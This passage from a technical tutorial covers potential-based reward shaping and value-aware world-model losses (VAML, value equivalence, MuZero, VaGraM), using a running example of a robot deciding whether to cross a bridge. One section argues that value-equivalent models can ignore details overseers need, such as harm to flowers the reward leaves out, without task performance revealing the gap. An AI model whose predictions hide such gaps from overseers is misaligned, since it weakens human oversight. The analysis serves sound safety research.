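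The potential can also use information that the world model lacks, including the recorded outcome. That outcome does not depend on the prediction, so it shifts the starting potential equally for every candidate prediction. Khabibullaev and Dandekar rely on the same property. Their agent saw only a small window around itself, while the potential used the whole map, and the cancellation still held for every path.

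In a longer forecast, the model's first prediction becomes the context for its second, so the starting potential of the second prediction depends on the first. If the developer sets the potential to zero after each prediction, the model can increase its reward by steering the first one towards a state with a low potential. The developer can avoid this by treating the whole forecast as one episode and setting the potential to zero only at the end.

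The result also holds when the best predictor is a distribution instead of a single answer, as it is under a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ towards a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, the best distribution is

$$p(y \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Adding the same constant to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which normalising cancels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a related result for policies with entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. For these policies, a potential shifts the scores of all actions in a state equally, so their probabilities don't change.

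This kind of shaping doesn't change which prediction scores best under the final reward, even if that reward is flawed. An accuracy reward will therefore still push the predicted chance that the bridge holds towards 0, whatever potential is used.

### Why GRPO may not notice the shaping

When GRPO scores only finished predictions, correct shaping has no effect. Every sample in a group starts from the same context, so each receives the same extra amount, $-\Phi(c)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. In the earlier group of six "collapses" and four "holds", where the recorded outcome was a collapse, subtracting 0.4 from every reward lowers the mean from 0.6 to 0.2 but leaves the advantages at about +0.82 and −1.22.

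If adding a value model's ratings changes the advantages in this kind of training, the ratings differ between finished predictions and the developer has changed the objective.

Shaping can help only if training assigns credit step by step. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes two modes of GRPO, one that gives a reward at the end of each output and one at the end of each reasoning step. *PAMT* (2026) applies the step-by-step approach to machine translation, assigning a potential to each partial chain of reasoning. Each step's reward is the change in potential, spread evenly over the step's tokens. The reward is positive if the step makes the reference translation more predictable under a reference model. Unless something cancels the last potential, these rewards add up to a bonus for reasoning that makes the reference translation predictable. This bonus changes the objective, though the change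 may well be desirable in translation.

Even with step-by-step rewards, correct shaping does less than one might expect. The usual method credits each token with all the rewards that come after it. For the token at position $k$, with a discount of 1 and final potentials of zero, the later payments cancel and leave

$$R(y) - \Phi(c, y_{1:k-1})$$

This is the final reward minus a number that depends on what the model has already written but not on the token it chooses next. Subtracting such a number, known as a baseline, changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. PPO's value model already provides a baseline. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if PPO's value model learns to predict the return minus the potential, the errors that drive its updates are the same with and without shaping. So a potential can help GRPO more, because GRPO has no value model.

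However, GRPO may already provide some of this benefit. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that even when GRPO rewards only finished outputs, it still assigns credit to parts of an output whenever samples in a group share the same opening. If five of ten predictions begin with "the deck sags", their average score roughly estimates how promising that opening is.

The way GRPO normalises step rewards can also undo the cancellation. If the algorithm subtracts a group average from each step's reward instead of from the total, it subtracts that average eight times for an eight-step prediction but only four times for a four-step one. The shaping then affects which prediction length training favours.

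### Which value model to use as the potential

Some training methods give more weight to rewards that come soon after a token. At the extreme, each token is credited only with its own reward. In the bridge example, the opening "the deck stays level" would then get +0.5 and "the deck sags" would get −0.3, so training would favour the less accurate prediction. The large negative reward that would correct this comes later and isn't credited to the opening.

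A better potential would avoid this. For a policy, the optimal value function is an especially good choice. With it, the best action in every state has an expected immediate shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. The equivalent for a predictor is the expected accuracy of the best way to finish the prediction. That is 0.6 for the bare context, 0.6 after "the deck sags" and 0.4 after "the deck stays level". The shaping rewards for the two openings are then 0 and −0.2, which ranks them correctly straight away.

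The robot's value model rates how good the predicted state is, not how accurate the finished prediction is likely to be. The theorem allows either rating as a potential, but in the bridge example the robot's value model ranks the two openings in the wrong order. It would help only where accurate predictions happen to be predictions of good outcomes. PPO's value model comes much closer to estimating the likely accuracy of the finished prediction.

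### Potentials from a learned value model

Wiewiora's result explains what a fixed potential does during learning. He compared two learners that estimate a Q-value for each action in each state. One receives the shaping reward, while the other receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$. The shaped learner's update error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

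If we group each potential with the Q-value for the same state, the first learner's error equals the second's, so both learners make the same updates from the same experience. The added $\Phi(s)$ is also the same for every action in a state, so learners that choose actions by comparing Q-values behave identically.

For a learner with a table of values, a fixed potential only changes the initial values. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic values avoid this in deterministic environments. A neural network's initial values are hard to set state by state, and Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, argue that shaping has a further advantage there, because training would quickly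 change the initial values, whereas the shaping reward keeps supplying the same information.

Grześ and Kudenko also showed that an agent can learn the potential while it learns the task. Their agent had to drive a car to the top of the right-hand hill and avoid the left-hand one. It learned values on two grids of positions and speeds at once, one fine and one much coarser. The agent used the coarse values as the potential. They became useful sooner because each one covered many fine states. The table shows the total reward collected after the same number of episodes, averaged over ten runs.

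| Fine grid | Episodes | Without shaping | With the learned potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 × 100 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

The advantage grew with the size of the problem. But all three versions are the same simple task, and a coarse value function works well there because neighbouring states tend to have similar values.

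Their second algorithm learns two models of the environment. One starts with the assumption that there are no walls and every action works as intended, and it improves as data come in. The agent uses the values from this optimistic model as the potential when it plans with its main model. The main model's transition probabilities still come from its own data, so the agent gets some benefits of optimism without the biased predictions that a value bonus would cause. In a maze, all three shaped versions of the algorithm learned faster than an unshaped version.

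A learned potential changes during training, which the original proof did not allow for. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it by adding the time of each visit:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

The shaping rewards still cancel when the potential changes during training, provided that the agent uses the same potential for a state when it leaves as it did when it entered. The potential does not have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko tested random potentials that kept changing throughout training. However, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial values, because initial values cannot reflect later changes in the potential.

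The timing condition is easy to violate. Suppose the value model rates "the deck stays level" at 0.9 when the world model writes it, but an update lowers the rating to 0.6 before the second shaping reward is computed. The first reward is +0.5, and the second is −0.6 instead of −0.9. That leaves 0.3 uncancelled, enough to make "holds" score higher than "collapses". The safest approach for GRPO is to freeze one copy of the value model until it has scored every stage of every sample in the group.

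Recent systems get their potentials from large pretrained models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving its potential throughout training, and applies Grześ's rule that terminal potentials must be zero. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by a language model without the potential-based form, and does not claim that they preserve the optimal policy. It adds that the results on changing potentials do not cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. Even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which policy is optimal. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the theory to potentials that depend on the learner's whole history.

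A learner's own value estimates are the most convenient source of a potential, but the evidence for using them is mixed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2025 study by Adamczyk and colleagues in which these estimates helped learning in some environments and made it worse in others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of adaptive methods and lists as an unresolved problem the relationship between how fast the reward changes and how stable the learner remains.

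### Learning speed and limited capacity

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly or reliably training finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow, for example by steering exploration away from the productive parts of the environment.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the difference in 160 runs with preregistered hypotheses and tests. In one of their two tasks, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. They compared two potentials that both satisfied the theorem. One used the length of the shortest open path to the goal, and the other used the straight-line distance. The path-based potential sped up learning at both field-of-view sizes tested. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed but more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early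 in training.

The rule about terminal potentials helps explain the deaths. The potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 near the goal. Lava ends the episode, so its potential also had to be 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards balanced out and lava was never the best choice, but an agent that had barely begun to learn would get a large immediate reward for dying. A world model could have a similar problem if its potentials are negative, as log-probabilities are, because finishing a prediction would then earn an immediate positive shaping reward however inaccurate the prediction was.

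When the agent had the smaller field of view, some runs with the better potential never learned the other task, where a wall replaced the lava, and the agents got stuck in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small positive reward the agent received at every step, even if it stood still, because the potential was negative and the discount was below 1. They added a constant to the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but the loops remained, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

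As long as the contexts come from recorded data and the final potentials are zero, shaping changes the expected reward of every possible world model by the same amount. It therefore preserves the ranking of the models that a small network can represent, so it cannot change which errors the network should avoid. For example, if the final reward were the average log-likelihood, the model with a single probability for the bridge and its nine lamps would still settle on 0.85. Only a change to that final reward could bring the probability closer to 0.4.

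## Scoring prediction errors by their effect on value

A value-aware loss lowers the shared probability $q$ for the bridge and its nine lamps from 0.85 to 0.4. This loss compares the value a planner would estimate from the world model's predictions with the true expected value in the real environment. The lamps don't affect the value, so errors about them add nothing to the loss, which is $(q-0.4)^2$.

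### From prediction errors to value errors

A planner rates an action by averaging the value function over the next states that the world model predicts. If the real probabilities are $p$ and the model's are $p_\theta$, the rating is wrong by

$$\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V(s')\Big|$$

*Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) explains why maximum likelihood is a reasonable way to keep this error small. The error is at most $\gamma$ times the largest absolute value times the total absolute difference between the two distributions, and that difference is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence, so it also lowers an upper bound on the value error.

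An upper bound on value error based on the distance between the predicted and true distributions can be far too high. Suppose a model correctly predicts a bridge's chance of holding but always gets the colour of the planks wrong. The L1 distance between the distributions is then 2, the largest possible, and the KL divergence is infinite, but the value error is zero because the colour doesn't affect value.

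Minimising the value error directly requires the value function, which the agent usually doesn't have before it has planned with the model. In 2017, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski got around this by choosing a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible value functions and guarding against the worst one:

$$L(s,a) = \sup_{V \in \mathcal{F}} \Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V(s')\Big|^2$$

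This is called value-aware model learning, or VAML. The choice of $\mathcal{F}$ determines which errors matter. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function between −1 and 1, the worst case is the total difference between the distributions, so a mistake about colour counts as much as a mistake about collapse. Mistakes about colour don't count if $\mathcal{F}$ contains only functions of whether the bridge holds.

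Asadi and colleagues found that when $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function that changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the worst-case loss is exactly $(C\,W)^2$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between $p$ and $p_\theta$. $W$ is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving some probability is its amount times the distance it moves. If "holds" and "collapses" are 1 apart, a prediction of $q$ gives $W = |q - 0.4|$.

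They also proved that value iteration, a standard planning method, produces a function in this class if the environment is smooth enough. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. The proof requires $\gamma K < 1$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, $K$ has to be below about 1.11. A bridge that holds a 50-kilogram robot but collapses under a 51-kilogram one could easily break this condition.

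The Wasserstein distance also depends on how the developer measures the distance between states. If grey planks are 0.1 away from red ones, predicting the wrong colour is penalised as much as an error of 0.1 in $q$. So this version limits the error in the planner's value estimates for every sufficiently smooth value function, but it also penalises errors in details that the robot's actual value function ignores.

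### Using the current value model

In 2018, Farahmand replaced the worst case with the value model the agent has at the time. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, write this iterative loss for a one-step prediction as

$$L_{\text{iter}} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim p_\theta}\big[V_\phi(\hat s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[V_\phi(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

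The agent alternates between improving the value model and fitting the world model to it. If the loss reaches zero and the rewards are known, a Bellman update gives the same result with the world model as with the real environment.

This loss penalises $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.3$ equally because both are off by 0.1, whereas a value bonus would favour predictions of good outcomes.

The iterative loss also tolerates mistakes in the value model better. Suppose the value model rates a collapsed bridge at 0.8 instead of 0. The loss becomes $0.04\,(q-0.4)^2$, which is 25 times smaller but still lowest at $q=0.4$. If an untrained value model rates both outcomes at 0.5, the loss is zero for every $q$, so the world model learns nothing about the bridge from this loss. Correct transition probabilities give zero loss whatever the value model's errors. Those errors do harm by directing a small world model's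 capacity to the wrong details, or by hiding important differences between outcomes.

### Value equivalence

Many models can achieve zero loss, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to describe them. They start from the Bellman operator, which carries out one Bellman update for a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state:

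$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\ s' \sim p}\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

Replacing the real rewards and transitions with the model's gives a second operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

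This can take only a small change. For example, a model could have a third possible prediction, a half-broken bridge with a value of 0.4, even though the real bridge is never half-broken. The table compares three models by the robot's expected value and by the chance of collapse, which the maintenance crew wants to know.

| Holds | Half-broken | Collapses | Expected value for the robot | Predicted chance of collapse |
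|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

All three are value equivalent for the robot and lead it to take the detour. Only the first is true, and the last predicts a state that never occurs.

Adding policies or functions to the two sets can only rule models out. Here, one more function is enough to determine the prediction. If $\mathcal{V}$ also contains the crew's function, which is 1 for a collapse and 0 otherwise, the model has to predict a collapse with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 of probability has to contribute 0.4 to the robot's expected value, so all of it must go to "holds". Grimm and colleagues show that requiring equivalence for every policy and function leaves only the true model, or no model at all if the network cannot represent the true one.

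Larger environments leave much more freedom in choosing a model. With 100 states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. By their bound, ten independent functions and enough policies to cover every action could leave up to 36,000 of these unfixed. A developer can then pick one of the remaining models that is easy to learn.

Grimm and colleagues compared this approach with maximum likelihood on a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling object, and cartpole. They limited the capacity of the models, trained them on data from random actions, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. Some tests used the true value functions of random policies, which a real learner would have to estimate. The advantage remained in tests that used only simple features or randomly generated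 neural networks instead.

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose functions. A model has proper value equivalence for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy. If the set contains every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

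Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break that guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may give it a low value, and the planner will then choose a different policy. Practical methods have to leave out almost all deterministic policies, because they train only on data from policies the agent has tried.

### How MuZero trains its model

The best-known use of this idea is MuZero, a DeepMind program that matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions inside the model and explores the promising ones more. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how each training step works.

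1. MuZero takes part of a recorded episode and encodes its first state $s_t$ as a list of numbers, $z^0 = h_\theta(s_t)$, called a latent state.
2. A dynamics network takes the recorded actions one at a time. For each, it outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward, $(z^{k+1}, u^k) = g_\theta(z^k, a_{t+k})$.
3. A prediction network outputs a policy and a value for each latent state, $(\pi^k, v^k) = f_\theta(z^k)$.
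4. The loss compares the predicted reward with the real reward, the policy with how often the search visited each action, and the value with a target built from later rewards.
5. Gradient steps adjust all three networks together to reduce the total over $K$ predicted steps.

The value target for step $k$ adds up the next $n$ real rewards and then uses the search's estimate of the value that remains:

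$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \gamma^j r_{t+k+j} + \gamma^n v^{\text{search}}_{t+k+n}$$

The loss never compares a latent state with the next observation, so two latent states that lead to the same predicted rewards, values and policies receive the same loss, whatever they leave out about the game.

In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues interpret this loss as a form of value equivalence, where the recorded action sequences correspond to the policies and MuZero's value and policy outputs correspond to the functions. They acknowledge that the comparison ignores many details. Their 2021 paper makes it more precise by showing that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A change to MuZero based on this result led to a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

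MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so it has only one latent state for the result of crossing the bridge. The value target is 1 on 40% of recorded crossings and 0 on the rest. With a squared error, the expected loss for a predicted value $v$ is

$$0.4\,(1-v)^2 + 0.6\,v^2$$

It is lowest at $v = 0.4$. The latent state after "cross" is therefore like the half-broken bridge, because it has the correct average value but does not represent the two outcomes being averaged.

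### How well MuZero's model evaluates policies

He et al. tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three games: cartpole, a deterministic version of a Moon-landing game, and Atari Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the agent would actually have earned.

The model evaluated the agent's current policy well over a few steps, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was ten steps for cartpole and the landing game and five for Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

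Unfamiliar actions made the errors worse. He et al. ran every sequence of eight actions in cartpole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the more the model misjudged its reward. In cartpole and the landing game, models saved early in training also made large errors on the better policies that the same agents learned later. Planning relies on the model most for these policies, because its purpose is to improve on what the agent already does. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

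He and colleagues tested how this affects planning by removing the value network from the search and relying on simulated play inside the model. They also removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all actions equally. In cartpole, the search worked to some degree but did much worse than the same search with the real game. In the landing game and Breakout, it failed completely.

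Guidance from the policy network helped, partly because it steered the search towards actions the model could evaluate accurately. With this guidance and enough simulations, planning with the model improved on the policy network alone in cartpole and the landing game, but by much less than planning with the real game did. In Breakout, planning with the model did not improve on the policy network.

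Even so, MuZero's complete agents, which include the value network, did substantially better when they planned than when they followed the policy network directly. He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly helps by giving the policy and value networks better internal representations. They did not train comparison models to predict observations, so the experiments don't show how much of the model's weakness comes from the value-based loss. Any model trained on a narrow range of behaviour might have similar trouble with unfamiliar actions.

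### When a stochastic model samples its predictions

Those three games are deterministic. For a stochastic world model, such as a language model that samples its prediction, the iterative loss uses the average value over all predicted outcomes, which often takes too much computation. A common shortcut is to sample one prediction and compare its value with the value of the outcome that occurred.

On the bridge, the squared error is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, so its expected value is

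$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

This is lowest at $q = 0$, where the world model always predicts a collapse and the planner assigns crossing a value of zero. The loss is 1 minus the accuracy reward that GRPO used on the same bridge, so it has the same bias towards the more likely outcome.

The error splits into three parts:

$$0.4 + 0.2\,q = (q-0.4)^2 + q(1-q) + 0.24$$

The first part is the iterative loss, the second is the variance in the value of the model's own predictions, and the third comes from the real bridge's randomness, which training cannot reduce. Training can lower the total by making the predictions less varied even as their average value gets worse.

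Averaging more sampled predictions before comparing them with the outcome helps because the variance term shrinks to $q(1-q)/k$ with $k$ samples. The best $q$ is then 0.30 for two samples, about 0.37 for four and about 0.39 for ten.

Voelcker and colleagues studied this problem in a family of losses with two settings, $m$ and $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat V(\hat s^{(m)}) - [\mathcal{T}^b V_{\text{tar}}](s^{(m)})\big)^2\Big]$$

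The world model predicts $m$ steps ahead to the state $\hat s^{(m)}$, while the environment reaches the real state $s^{(m)}$. The target adds the next $b$ real rewards to the value that $V_{\text{tar}}$, an older copy of the value model, assigns to the real state reached after them. Setting $b=0$ gives the one-sample version of the iterative loss, while MuZero uses $m$ and $b$ of at least 1. With $m=0$, the loss trains only the value model, from real states.

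They call a loss uncalibrated if there is some environment, and some class of models containing all the correct ones, for which a model with the lowest expected loss is incorrect. The table gives their classification.

| Loss | Deterministic model | Stochastic model |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative ($m \ge 1$, $b = 0$) | calibrated | uncalibrated, but correctable |
| MuZero ($m \ge 1$, $b \ge 1$) | calibrated | uncalibrated, with no simple correction for value updates |
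| Ordinary value learning ($m = 0$, $b \ge 1$) | calibrated | calibrated |

Voelcker and colleagues apply these labels to random and deterministic environments, but their proofs for stochastic models rely on random outcomes. The results also concern losses computed from samples, so the iterative loss remains calibrated if training uses exact averages instead.

The proof for the iterative loss also assumes that no state has exactly the expected value, but the half-broken bridge does. If the model can predict this state, doing so every time gives an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.4 for always predicting a collapse. Training then teaches the model to predict a state that has the right value but doesn't exist.

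Such a state often exists when states vary continuously. If the value function is continuous and the state space is connected, every value between the lowest and the highest belongs to some state. Voelcker and colleagues use this to prove that, under some further technical conditions, a deterministic model can give the correct expected value even in a random environment.

But that result holds only for one step. Suppose the robot walks on if the bridge holds and swims if it collapses. Every recorded sequence of "cross, then walk on" then comes from a crossing where the bridge held. A deterministic model trained on these sequences would value this plan at 1, so a search that looks two steps ahead would rate crossing at 1 instead of 0.4 and send the robot over the bridge.

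### Correcting the loss

The excess variance comes from the world model, which can produce as many samples as needed. Voelcker and colleagues therefore estimate the variance from several predictions and subtract it. For two predictions with values $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a real outcome with value $y$, the corrected loss simplifies to a product:

$$\Big(\frac{v_1+v_2}{2} - y\Big)^2 - \Big(\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}\Big)^2 = (v_1-y)(v_2-y)$$

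In the bridge example, the model now incurs a loss only when both of its predictions are wrong. The expected loss is $0.6\,q^2 + 0.4\,(1-q)^2$, which is lowest when $q$ has its correct value of 0.4.

The proof subtracts the model's variance divided by the number of samples, $k$, but the formula in the main text subtracts the ordinary sample variance. These corrections match on average only for $k=2$. With four samples, the main-text formula would subtract too much and move the best $q$ to about 0.43.

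This correction cannot fully repair the MuZero loss, because that loss also trains the value model. Suppose the world model is perfect and predicts "holds" 40% of the time. Its sampled prediction is independent of what happened in the recorded crossing, so the targets for both "holds" and "collapses" are still 0 in 60% of cases. Both values drift towards 0.4, and the value model stops distinguishing a standing bridge from a collapsed one. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the world model with the corrected iterative loss and the value model with ordinary value learning.

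The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states and ten possible successors per state. When transitions were nearly deterministic, the corrected iterative loss brought no benefit. With more randomness, it reliably gave a lower value error than the alternatives, including a maximum-likelihood baseline. The uncorrected MuZero loss did badly even in nearly deterministic environments, because the models began training with highly random predictions.

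The larger tests used seven difficult control tasks, three with a simulated humanoid and four with a simulated dog. Correcting the MuZero loss clearly helped on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Correcting the iterative loss had a smaller effect: it made the world model's predictions more varied without noticeably changing the value-aware error. The best results on the humanoid tasks came from a deterministic model with the uncorrected iterative loss. Because the simulator is deterministic, these tasks test stochastic models but not random outcomes. The evidence for the correction is therefore strongest in the small environments, although the mathematical argument for it should also apply to language models, which normally sample their predictions.

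### Questions the value function ignores

Suppose the robot's route to the bridge crosses a flower bed, and its reward ignores flowers. A person reviewing the plan asks what will happen to the flowers. A value-equivalent model can predict anything about them and still lead to perfect plans for the robot. *Proper Value Equivalence* proves more generally that a model may assign any dynamics to a part of the state that never affects the value of the policies under consideration.

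This is a serious objection to using value-aware losses to build systems that people can oversee. Overseers most need predictions about the flowers when the reward has wrongly left them out, but in that case the loss doesn't train the model to predict them. Good performance on the robot's task wouldn't reveal the gap. Changing the reward later wouldn't fix the existing model, because it may never have learned what happens to flowers.

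A natural fix is to train the model on other targets as well. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tried this with MuZero by adding a loss for reconstructing observations. The model became slightly more accurate, and the agent behaved much the same. This suggests that the extra information need not reduce performance much. However, a small model would have to split its capacity between the two tasks, which is the problem value-aware losses were meant to solve.

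Extra targets can also conflict with the value-aware loss. Suppose the bridge's deck is one metre high if it holds and at ground level if it collapses. A deterministic model that minimises the squared error in height predicts 0.4 metres. If no robot can cross a deck at that height, the value of the predicted state is 0, but the value-aware loss is lowest when that value is 0.4. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two losses agree in general only if the value function is linear, up to a constant, in the features the model predicts.

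A separate output for the maintenance crew would avoid this conflict. Training it with a likelihood loss to predict whether the bridge collapses could teach it the correct probability of 0.6, even if the latent state still resembled a half-broken bridge. The flowers would need another output, and a developer would have to anticipate that need.

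## Making value-based model losses work in practice

Computing a value-aware loss requires running the value model on states that the world model predicts. In the bridge example, there were only two such states, and the value model had been trained on both. In continuous control, a state is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. A half-trained world model can predict states that no robot has been in, and the value model's output for those states is arbitrary.

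### Predictions outside the data

Suppose a robot is walking along a ten-metre bridge. Its next recorded position is 3 metres, to which the value model assigns a value of 0.6. The value model was trained only on positions between 0 and 10 metres, but a neural network returns a number for any input, and this one happens to return 0.6 at 45 metres too. A world model that predicts 45 metres therefore has a loss of zero. If the next update to the value model changes its output at 45 metres to −2, the loss jumps to 6.76. Gradient steps then move the prediction in whichever direction brings its value back towards 0.6, which may be further from the bridge.

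Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a value-aware loss on a pendulum swing-up task. They first trained a policy and a value model without a world model, saving the value model every 200 steps. They then trained world models against the saved value models in order, switching to the next one every 1,000 training steps. A linear world model stayed stable under the value-aware loss and had a lower value error than a linear model trained on squared error. A small neural network fitted the first value model well, but its error grew rapidly once the value model changed. It had learned to predict states that the pendulum could not reach.

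One fix is to add some squared error to the loss, which pulls predictions back towards the data. A weight of 0.01 was enough to stabilise the pendulum task, but on cartpole the agent still did much worse than one whose world model was trained with ordinary likelihood.

### Weighting errors by the value gradient

Voelcker and colleagues' own method, the value-gradient weighted model loss (VaGraM), runs the value model only on recorded states. It handles each recorded transition as follows.

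1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla V_\phi(s')$ at the recorded next state. Each entry $g_i$ is the slope of the value model along one dimension of the state.
2. Let $e_i$ be the world model's error in dimension $i$. For small errors, the difference in value is approximately $\sum_i g_i e_i$.
3. Squaring this gives a first-order version of the value-aware loss, $\big(\sum_i g_i e_i\big)^2$.
4. Replace the square of the sum with a sum of squares:

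$$L_{\text{VaGraM}} = \sum_i g_i^2\, e_i^2$$

The last step prevents errors in different dimensions from cancelling. Suppose the state has two dimensions, the robot's distance from the edge of the bridge and its distance along the bridge. At the recorded next state, the value rises by 2 for each metre farther from the edge and by 0.1 for each metre forward. The table compares three predictions.

| Error in distance from edge (m) | Error in distance along bridge (m) | Squared error | First-order loss | VaGraM |
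|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| −0.2 | 4.0 | 16.04 | 0 | 0.320 |

Squared error is lower for the second prediction, but VaGraM's loss is lower for the first, because a mistake about the edge matters more. The third prediction is 4 metres off, yet its first-order loss is zero because its two errors have equal and opposite effects on the estimated value. VaGraM penalises both errors. The first-order approximation is also meaningless for an error this large.

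For any single transition, VaGraM is lowest only when the prediction equals the recorded next state, unless one of the value model's slopes is zero. A faulty value model can therefore weight the errors wrongly, but it cannot pull a sufficiently flexible world model towards a state that never occurred. VaGraM multiplied by the number of state dimensions is also an upper bound on the first-order loss. Voelcker and colleagues tried limiting large errors with a second-order term instead, but this performed worse.

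The derivation assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic, and the bridge shows why. Take the deck that is 1 metre high with probability 0.4 and at ground level with probability 0.6. If the slope of the value model is $g_1$ at 1 metre and $g_0$ at the ground, the height that minimises VaGraM is

$$h = \frac{0.4\, g_1^2}{0.4\, g_1^2 + 0.6\, g_0^2}$$

If the value model is equally steep at both outcomes, the prediction is 0.4 metres, the same as with squared error. If it is twice as steep at 1 metre, the prediction rises to about 0.73 metres. If it is flat near the ground, because a collapsed bridge is useless whether it lies at 0 or 5 centimetres, the model always predicts an intact bridge. The weights depend on how steep the value model is around each outcome, which is unrelated to how likely that outcome is.

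### Tests with small models and distracting detail

Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM inside MBPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. MBPO's usual world model has four hidden layers of 200 neurons, and at that size VaGraM and maximum likelihood did equally well. When they shrank the model to three layers of 64 neurons, and then to two, the likelihood-trained models quickly got worse, and the smallest could not keep the robot upright even briefly. VaGraM kept nearly all of its performance.

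Part of the gap between VaGraM and MBPO comes from the form of their world models' predictions rather than from the value-based loss. MBPO's model predicts a Gaussian distribution, whereas VaGraM's predicts a single state. When Voelcker and colleagues trained a small single-state model on ordinary squared error, it did much better than the Gaussian one, although it became unstable in longer training. VaGraM still earned consistently more reward than either.

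Voelcker and colleagues also added extra dimensions to the robot's observations, which changed erratically and affected neither the robot nor its reward. With five extra dimensions, VaGraM and likelihood training both did about as well as without them. With 15, VaGraM did significantly better, and replacing the Gaussian model with a single-state one did not restore likelihood training's performance. With 20, neither method could reliably keep the robot upright. The researchers attribute this to the value model having too little data to learn which dimensions were irrelevant.

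Results on the standard tasks are less favourable. After correcting a bug in their first published results, Voelcker and colleagues found that VaGraM matched MBPO on half-cheetah and a two-legged walker but was unstable on Ant, a four-legged robot. The value model's gradients varied sharply from state to state on Ant, even though VaGraM already clips the largest 5% of them. Normalising the value network removed the instability but worsened performance on the other two tasks. So a developer with a large enough world model and few distractions gains nothing from VaGraM and risks instability.

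### Keeping the value model up to date

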